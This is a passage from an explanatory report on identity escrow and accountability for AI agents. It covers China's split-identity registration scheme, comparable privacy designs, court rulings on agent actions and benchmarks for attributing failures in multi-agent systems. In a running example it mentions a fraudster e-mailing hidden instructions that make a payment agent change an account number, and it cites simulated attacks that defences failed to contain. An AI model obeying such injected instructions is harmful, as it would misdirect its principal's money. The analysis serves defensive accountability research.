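4. The owner installs a program from the Center, called a connector, on the computer where the agent runs. The agent generates a key pair, and the Center issues a credential that links the agent's public key to the owner's digital identifier.
5. The national internet registry gives the agent a public address that looks like an e-mail address.

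The owner goes through the face check only once, and adding another agent requires only a new key and credential. If the bakery registered as a company, a government database of organisations would take the ministry's place. He and his colleagues consider that case less sensitive, because most information about who runs a company is already public.

After registration, the information is distributed like this:

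| Holder | What it stores | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ministry of Public Security | 7302 and the owner's name | The agents |
| State Information Center | 7302, the owner's digital identifier, and the agents' keys and addresses | The name |
| Internet registry | The agent's address, public key and location on the network | The reference and the name |
| Oven seller's payment service | The agent's address and the proof it gave for each call | The reference and the name |

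The pairwise reference is the only thing the ministry's and the Center's records have in common. It never appears in a credential, so a service can't pass it on.

The log in this system is spread across the services. When an agent calls a service that requires accountability, the service checks the proof that the agent belongs to a verified principal and stores that proof. To trace the $18,000, a legal authority takes the agent's address from this record and orders the State Information Center to hand over the reference, 7302. The authority then orders the ministry to name the owner behind that reference. Only the authority ever holds both the link from the agent to the reference and the link from the reference to the owner. The seller cannot learn the owner's name on its own and depends on the authority to start the process.

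Registration is voluntary under current law, but a service can refuse agents without credentials. If most banks and shops did, an owner would have little choice but to register.

### What its designers concede

He and colleagues acknowledge that the system is not a threshold scheme. Encryption would not protect an identity if the Chinese state compelled both bodies to reveal it, and no technical control would reject an improper request with official authorisation. They concede that a cryptographic threshold would resist abuse better. They didn't use one because the ministry's existing national service already returned anonymous references, and changing that service was beyond their mandate.

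They describe the Ministry of Public Security and the State Information Center as distinct organisations with different mandates and oversight. But the ministry also runs China's police, so in a police investigation the investigators and the holder of the names would belong to the same ministry. The investigators would then need only the Center's cooperation to learn the owner's identity.

He and colleagues argue that two separate orders at least leave two sets of records. The Center can log which reference it surrendered, and the ministry can log which one it resolved. But no oversight body can currently combine the logs, because it would then hold both halves of the identity. Auditors can therefore check individual steps but cannot follow a whole trace. Publishing totals would partly help, because the Center's count of surrendered references should match the ministry's count of resolved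 ones.

Neither body would tell the bakery's owner about the trace. The legal authority could, but the system doesn't require it to, so the owner would have no opportunity to contest the seller's claim while still anonymous.

The agent also uses the same public address everywhere, so the oven seller, a flour supplier and a delivery company could compare records and assemble a profile of everything it had done with them. The profile wouldn't contain a name, but He and colleagues concede that no identity system can stop people from recognising a principal by what the agent does.

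Two other weaknesses affect the seller more than the owner. First, a fraudster could pay a student to pass the face check, then register any number of agents in the student's name. A trace would lead to the student instead of the fraudster. The researchers expect a black market in such registrations, since other real-name systems have produced them. Second, a shop can ban a dishonest agent but not the person behind it, who can register a new agent and come back.

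The State Information Center can disable all of a person's agents at once without knowing who the person is. The rules allow this only when an authorised government agency formally requests it, but again no technical barrier enforces them. He and colleagues do not specify which agencies qualify or how the owner could appeal. Losing its purchasing, bookkeeping and customer service agents on the same morning might harm the bakery more than being named would.

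The people who wrote this account have a stake in the system. Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped to develop the system and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. His co-authors work for the State Information Center, the internet registry and the database of organisations. Outsiders cannot inspect or reproduce the system. The weaknesses the designers admit are more credible than their favourable claims, because they had no obvious reason to invent them. They decline to judge whether Chinese courts constrain the authorities well enough for such a system to be appropriate, but they say that nobody should deploy it where courts fail to do so.

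### Whether the Chinese system has launched

He and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that the system was built and would launch in the third quarter. The launch is unconfirmed. They intend to report how often authorities have traced an agent, but warned that some figures might never pass the government's review. They also said in advance that they would not treat a count of zero as proof of success, because it could mean either that the system deters abuse or that few people use it.

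Other Chinese projects to identify agents are under way. On 26 June 2026, the national standards body announced seven guidance documents on connecting agents, partly to address weak traceability, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026). Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that by late July, organisers had issued more than 2,000 identity codes to agents in important industries. Each code is meant to be a unique, traceable "digital identity card".

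A government research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, is building a separate identity network. Its second centre, after one in Beijing, began a trial in Xiamen on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *厦门智能体可信互联中心启动试运行* (2026). The centre registers agents, checks their identities and helps them find one another. An official from the institute said that such a network should show who an agent is, whom it represents and who is responsible if something goes wrong. The institute has since opened the network to the public, according to the headline of Securities Times' *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入*.

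These projects show that China is giving identities to a growing number of agents, but they are not evidence that the system of He and colleagues is in use. The published descriptions of the codes and the Xiamen centre do not mention splitting the owner's identity between two bodies.

### Comparison with Chaum's design

| | Chaum's 1981 design | Connected cars | Concordium | China's identity layer |
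|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who verifies the name? | The authority that compiles the roster | Nobody; the system verifies the device | An identity provider | The Ministry of Public Security, or a database of organisations |
| Who holds the link? | The authority has the application, and each mix can undo one layer | The registration, pseudonym and two linkage authorities | The identity provider and three Guardians, two of whom must cooperate | The ministry has the name, and the State Information Center has the agents |
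| What triggers an opening? | The mix operators agree, for example after a default | Reports of misbehaviour | A Swiss court order | Orders to both bodies |
| Who learns the result? | Whoever sees the random strings and the application | Everyone learns which pseudonyms to ignore, but nobody learns a name | The Authority | The legal authority |
| What record remains? | The random strings, which prove the link | A public list of exclusions; internal logs are only recommended | Concordium mentions none | Two logs that nobody can combine |
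| Are there independent mixes? | Yes, several in a cascade | One organisation shuffles requests | No | No |
| Does it hide traffic? | Yes, with batches and dummy items | Partly, when cars request certificates | No | No; the designers leave this problem to others |
| What happens in the oven case? | The seller can learn the buyer's name | The buyer's agents lose access | The court can obtain the name | The authority can obtain the name |

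All three newer systems keep Chaum's separation between the organisation that knows a participant's identity and the pseudonym that others see, but they mostly drop his protection against people who watch the network. The SCMS comes closest to keeping that protection, with a relay and shuffled requests. However, one organisation does all the shuffling, and the cars then broadcast their positions openly. Someone who recorded every message could follow a car along its route even as its certificates changed.

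Concordium and the Chinese system do not mix traffic, so an internet provider and a payment service could identify the bakery by comparing the times in their records, without asking a court or an escrow keeper.

These systems have a practical reason to leave out slow mixes, since a collision warning is useless after an hour and few shops would wait that long for a payment. An agent log could still add a mix cascade to an identity system like Concordium's or China's, but the cascade would hide only who submitted each record, not the payment itself.

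## Why naming the user may not settle who is responsible for an agent's action

Tracing a letter to its sender usually identifies the person who chose the words, but the principal behind an agent's payment may not have chosen the account, the amount or even the seller. When the escrow keepers open the June pseudonym, the court learns that the registry certified this key for Marlow Street Bakery. The signature shows that something with access to the key signed the record of the $18,000 payment. Neither fact explains why the money went to the wrong account.

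### Where the wrong account number could have come from

In the running example, the messages show that the seller's agent supplied the right account number and the bakery's agent paid a different one. Any of five parties could have caused this:

| Source of the error | What might have happened | Evidence needed besides the name |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery | The owner told the agent to pay "the usual account", which belongs to another supplier | The owner's instruction |
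| The firm that set up the agent | It switched off the check that compares accounts with invoices | The firm's settings, and the date it changed them |
| The model's developer | A new version of the model began to swap digits in long numbers | The model version, and similar errors at other customers |
| The maker of a tool | A program for reading invoices mistook an 8 for a 3 | The tool's output, exactly as the agent received it |
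| A stranger | A fraudster e-mailed the agent hidden instructions to change the account number | The e-mail, and the owner of the account that received the money |

The opened name and the valid signature are the same in all five cases. Nguyen and Husain point out that identity checks establish who is calling but not what is running under that identity. In their simulations, every attempt to substitute a different model succeeded without their system's model check and failed with it. But the system does not protect against instructions hidden in the data an agent reads. If a fraudster's e-mail misled the bakery's agent, the agent would still have the right key, model and instructions.

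The log's design also limits which of these causes an investigator can tell apart. The sample essay in ComplexDiscovery notes that a log may record who approved a payment but not how long that person looked at it. The reduced record has this gap because "Given before payment" could describe either a careful check or one tap that approved forty payments.

The same essay warns that a missing record is not always evidence that something didn't happen. For example, the absence of an e-mail from a fraudster in the log counts against the fraud theory only if the log would have recorded such an e-mail.

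### How courts and legislators treat an agent's acts

The oven seller may not need to know the cause. A buyer ordinarily owes the price until the seller receives it, whatever went wrong on the buyer's side, so knowing the bakery's name could be enough for the seller to win. The bakery would then need the other evidence to recover its loss from the software firm or the toolmaker. Someone who has no contract with the principal, such as the target of a defamatory article, usually has to show that somebody was at fault, so the cause matters from the start.

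Courts have so far treated AI systems as tools and looked for the person or company using them. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company, because the assistant in its Comet browser shopped in customers' password-protected Amazon accounts. On 4 August 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted an order that had blocked the assistant. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court found the user, not Perplexity, had "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon's claims under two anti-hacking laws would probably fail. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how such laws apply to agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court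 left the ruling in place in September.

The result depended on the route the data took. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity and receives instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. Cooley notes that the court might decide differently if an agent had more autonomy or if the company's servers contacted the website directly. If the bakery's agent ran on a software firm's servers and logged in to the bank from there, a court might find that the firm had accessed the bank's computers.

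The ruling is consistent with a log that traces an agent's actions to the principal, but it does not settle who pays for an agent's mistake. It is a preliminary ruling on anti-hacking laws only, and it leaves contract and negligence claims open. The judges found "little to no existing caselaw" on assigning responsibility for AI agents, in a passage quoted by the EFF, which had filed a brief supporting Perplexity's position.

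Two other decisions, both discussed by ComplexDiscovery, took a similar view. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal declined to treat an airline's chatbot as a legal entity separate from the airline. In February 2026, a magistrate judge in Michigan reasoned that generative AI systems are tools, not persons, when deciding whether a litigant's prompts were protected from disclosure. *Moffatt* and the Amazon decision both attributed the tool's conduct to the party it served, which was the airline in *Moffatt* and the shopper in the Amazon case. However, those two decisions interpret different laws, and neither involved an agent that a stranger had deceived.

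Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute what caused the harm and how much of the fault was theirs. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. An injured person can therefore claim against the maker of a defective program without proving negligence. The directive compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so the oven seller could not use it to collect an unpaid bill.

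### Agents that share a key

Suppose the bakery's purchasing agent starts four sub-agents, which read the invoice, check the account number, make the payment and file the receipt. If they sign with their parent's key, as sub-agents can in the Chinese system that He and colleagues describe, any of the five agents could have signed the $18,000 record. An investigator with no other evidence would have a one-in-five chance of guessing which one did.

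If each sub-agent wrote its own name in the record before signing, that name would be only as trustworthy as the agents themselves, because any of the other four could write the same name and sign just as validly.

The uncertainty could cost the bakery a lot if another company had supplied the payment sub-agent, because the signature could not prove that this sub-agent had sent the money. Giving each running copy its own short-lived key, as described earlier, would fix this. Even then, the signature would identify only the sub-agent that made the payment, not the one that misread the invoice, which may have signed nothing.

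### Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Researchers call this problem failure attribution, and since 2025 they have tested how well AI models can solve it by reading logs. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. Human experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

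The experts called a mistake decisive if correcting it, while leaving the earlier steps alone and letting the later ones adjust, would turn a failed run into a successful one. If a run contained several decisive mistakes, they counted the earliest as the cause.

The study's summary reports 53.5% accuracy for agents and 14.2% for steps, but no single method achieved both. When OpenAI's GPT-4o read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 8.7% of the time, less than the 11.6% expected from guessing. When it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed, it named the right step 14.2% of the time but the right agent only 32.1%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, every method's accuracy for steps was close to zero.

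Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* that these logs were also incomplete, because they contained what each agent wrote but not what it had received. They found that in at least 21% of the cases, a developer could not reliably identify the cause of the failure from such a log. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures with complete logs and removed information to see how much it mattered.

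| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, whole log at once (2025) | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Who&When, one step at a time (2025) | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, agents' outputs only (2026) | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, complete logs (2026) | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Who&When, with DuoTrace (2026) | 72.3% | 50.0% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced DuoTrace in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*. It first learns what successful runs look like, then picks out the 20% of steps that look most unusual and passes them to a language model, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. This helped every method they tried, but the best combination found the right step in only 31.0% of the longer logs, compared with 58.7% of the shorter ones. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026)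 likewise found that every method it tested was much worse at identifying the responsible step than the responsible agent.

Tracing information back to its source does not solve the problem either. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly worked out that Braintree and Honolulu are the US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart. An agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reached the final answer. Someone who traced the answer to its source would arrive at a program that had made no mistake. BLADE therefore examines how each agent used the information it received. On 1,228 failures, some planted by researchers, it found the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than reading the whole log at once did, depending on the set.

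These results create a difficulty for a private log. The reduced record encrypts what agents receive because it is so revealing, but in TraceElephant, removing that information lowered accuracy in identifying the step at fault from 30% to 19%. A court could have this information decrypted, but only if somebody had logged all the steps that led to the payment.

People also find it hard to identify which agent caused a failure. The three experts who marked the Who&When failures spent about 27 minutes on each and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their answers. Who&When and TraceElephant also define the cause differently. Suppose one sub-agent misreads the bakery's invoice at step 12, and another, whose job is to check the number, misses the error at step 15. Correcting either step would have saved the $18,000. Under Who&When's definition, the first sub-agent is responsible because its mistake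 came first. Under TraceElephant's, the checker is responsible because the mistake was still recoverable until the checker missed it. A court dividing the loss between the two sub-agents' suppliers would have to choose one definition or hold both suppliers responsible.

The experiments used research questions and coding tasks, not payments, and newer models may well do better. But if a method identifies the wrong agent in 28 of 100 cases, an investigator can use it only to decide where to look. It is more useful for finding patterns across many failures. When Zhang, Yin and colleagues combined the results for one system, all three of their methods correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An auditor with a month of the bakery's records might therefore find its weakest sub-agent more reliably than a court could explain one payment.

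### Principals who lend their names

Suppose the buyer of the oven is the fraudster described earlier, who pays a student to register and runs agents in the student's name. The student gets $200, and the $18,000 goes to the fraudster's account. The escrow keepers later follow every rule and give the court the student's name.

He and colleagues call a registered user who is not responsible for the agent's action a straw principal. Some straw principals are paid, some are coerced, and some are victims of identity theft who may not know that the registration exists. Cryptographic protection against false accusation does not help them, because the registration is genuine and the right key signed the record. He and colleagues admit that the law can therefore find a specific person without finding the one responsible.

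If each person needed only one face check, 100 agents in the student's name would cost the fraudster only $2 each. Requiring a new face check for every agent would give the student 100 chances to back out, but it would also burden every honest user. Even at $200 per agent, the fraudster would make a large profit on one oven.

The student's name is still a lead. The police can ask the student who paid the $200 and how they met that person, and can find out who owns the account that received the money. The court should treat the name as the start of an investigation and hear the student before holding them liable. The student probably can't repay $18,000, so the seller may win the case and still recover nothing.

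### Stopping an agent without naming anyone

Naming the user eight months later cannot prevent harm that took a few minutes. The delay matters less for the oven, because a payment in February can make up for one missed in June. It matters much more if an agent publishes someone's medical history, because no judgment can make the information private again. The prospect of being named may deter a fraudster, but it cannot deter an agent from misreading an invoice, and at most gives the principal a reason to supervise the agent more closely.

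An agent can also repeat the harm while the court deliberates. If a fraudster's agents cheated one seller an hour, they would cheat about 5,800 sellers in eight months. If the registry cut them off after a day, they would cheat only 24, at a cost of $432,000.

The registry can revoke a registration without opening the pseudonym, much as China's State Information Center can. Revocation also works against straw principals, because it stops the agents whether or not the registered name belongs to the person behind them, and the fraudster then has to find another student.

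In the running example, the registry could publish a list of cancelled pseudonyms for sellers to check before shipping. Cancelling just the June pseudonym would stop a fraudster only until 1 July. To exclude the fraudster for longer, the registry could publish a seed that reveals a device's later pseudonyms but not its owner, as the connected cars' system does.

Revocation does not compensate anyone, and He and colleagues argue that it needs the same safeguards as the power to reveal a name. They have not settled whether it would only block new registrations or also cancel existing credentials. The seller in the oven case can already use the hash and the random string to prove that the payment went to a different account, which a competitor who invented a complaint could not do. On that evidence, the registry could start by suspending the pseudonym for a day and inviting the bakery's agent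 to reply.

### Victims who depend on the authorities

Under identity escrow, the injured party cannot find out who injured them. He and colleagues defend this as a deliberate choice, because any method that let victims look up a name would also work for the platforms and trading partners the system is meant to protect people from. They acknowledge that this disadvantages victims and say that readers who find it unacceptable should reject the model.

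He and his colleagues warn that officials may gradually extend a power meant for serious crimes to minor offences and civil disputes. The oven seller's claim is a civil dispute, so rules strict enough to prevent that expansion would also exclude the seller.

Bystanders are in a weaker position than sellers. He et al. concede that their system can attribute only actions that carry a signature or a proof of registration. If an agent publishes a defamatory article on a website that requires neither, the victim has no pseudonym to give a judge and must rely on ordinary evidence, such as the website's account records.

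A court could reduce this dependence by helping the seller without disclosing the buyer's name. Once it knew the buyer was Marlow Street Bakery, it could forward the claim, collect the money and pay the seller. The seller would be no worse off, and a false claimant would not learn who the buyer was.

### Four views of what makes agents accountable

According to He and colleagues, only a path to a definite legal person carries legal force. This is persuasive for the oven seller, who wants money from a particular buyer. It is less persuasive when the victim already knows of a company that may be liable, such as the firm that set up the agent. The person identified may also not be the one responsible, so a name without a record of what happened can lead a court to the wrong defendant.

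Alan Chan and colleagues, who study the governance of AI agents, put more weight on visibility and have proposed identifiers for agents, real-time monitoring and logs of what agents do. Opening an escrowed identity reveals who the user is, but only a record of the agent's steps can show whether the bakery, a tool or a stranger caused the error. These measures also reduce users' privacy, a drawback that He and colleagues credit Chan's group with describing carefully.

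The software vendors' rule that no agent may be anonymous suits an agent inside one company, where the employer knows its staff and answers for what they do. The rule is harder to justify for a small bakery whose agent buys from strangers, because every seller would learn the bakery's name to guard against a dispute that rarely happens.

Nguyen and Husain's work supports a fourth view, that preventing harm matters more than tracing it. They found that some models refused attacks that others carried out, so an organisation cannot rely on the model to protect it. Even with all their checks in place, the system failed to contain 16% of the simulated attacks. He and colleagues want a way to trace such failures to a named person.

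The best approach depends on whether somebody can repair the harm and who already knows the principal:

| Kind of action | What helps most | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A purchase that goes unpaid | A path to the buyer's name | Money repairs the harm, and the buyer owes it whoever made the mistake |
| Disclosure of a medical file | Checks before the agent acts | Nobody can make the file secret again |
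| Small errors that affect many customers | Monitoring under pseudonyms | Each loss is too small for a court, but the pattern is visible without names |
| Work inside one company | A name on every record | The company already knows who runs each agent |
| An attack on a bystander | Quick removal by the website, then a path to the name | The harm grows while the article stays online, and the victim may also want damages |
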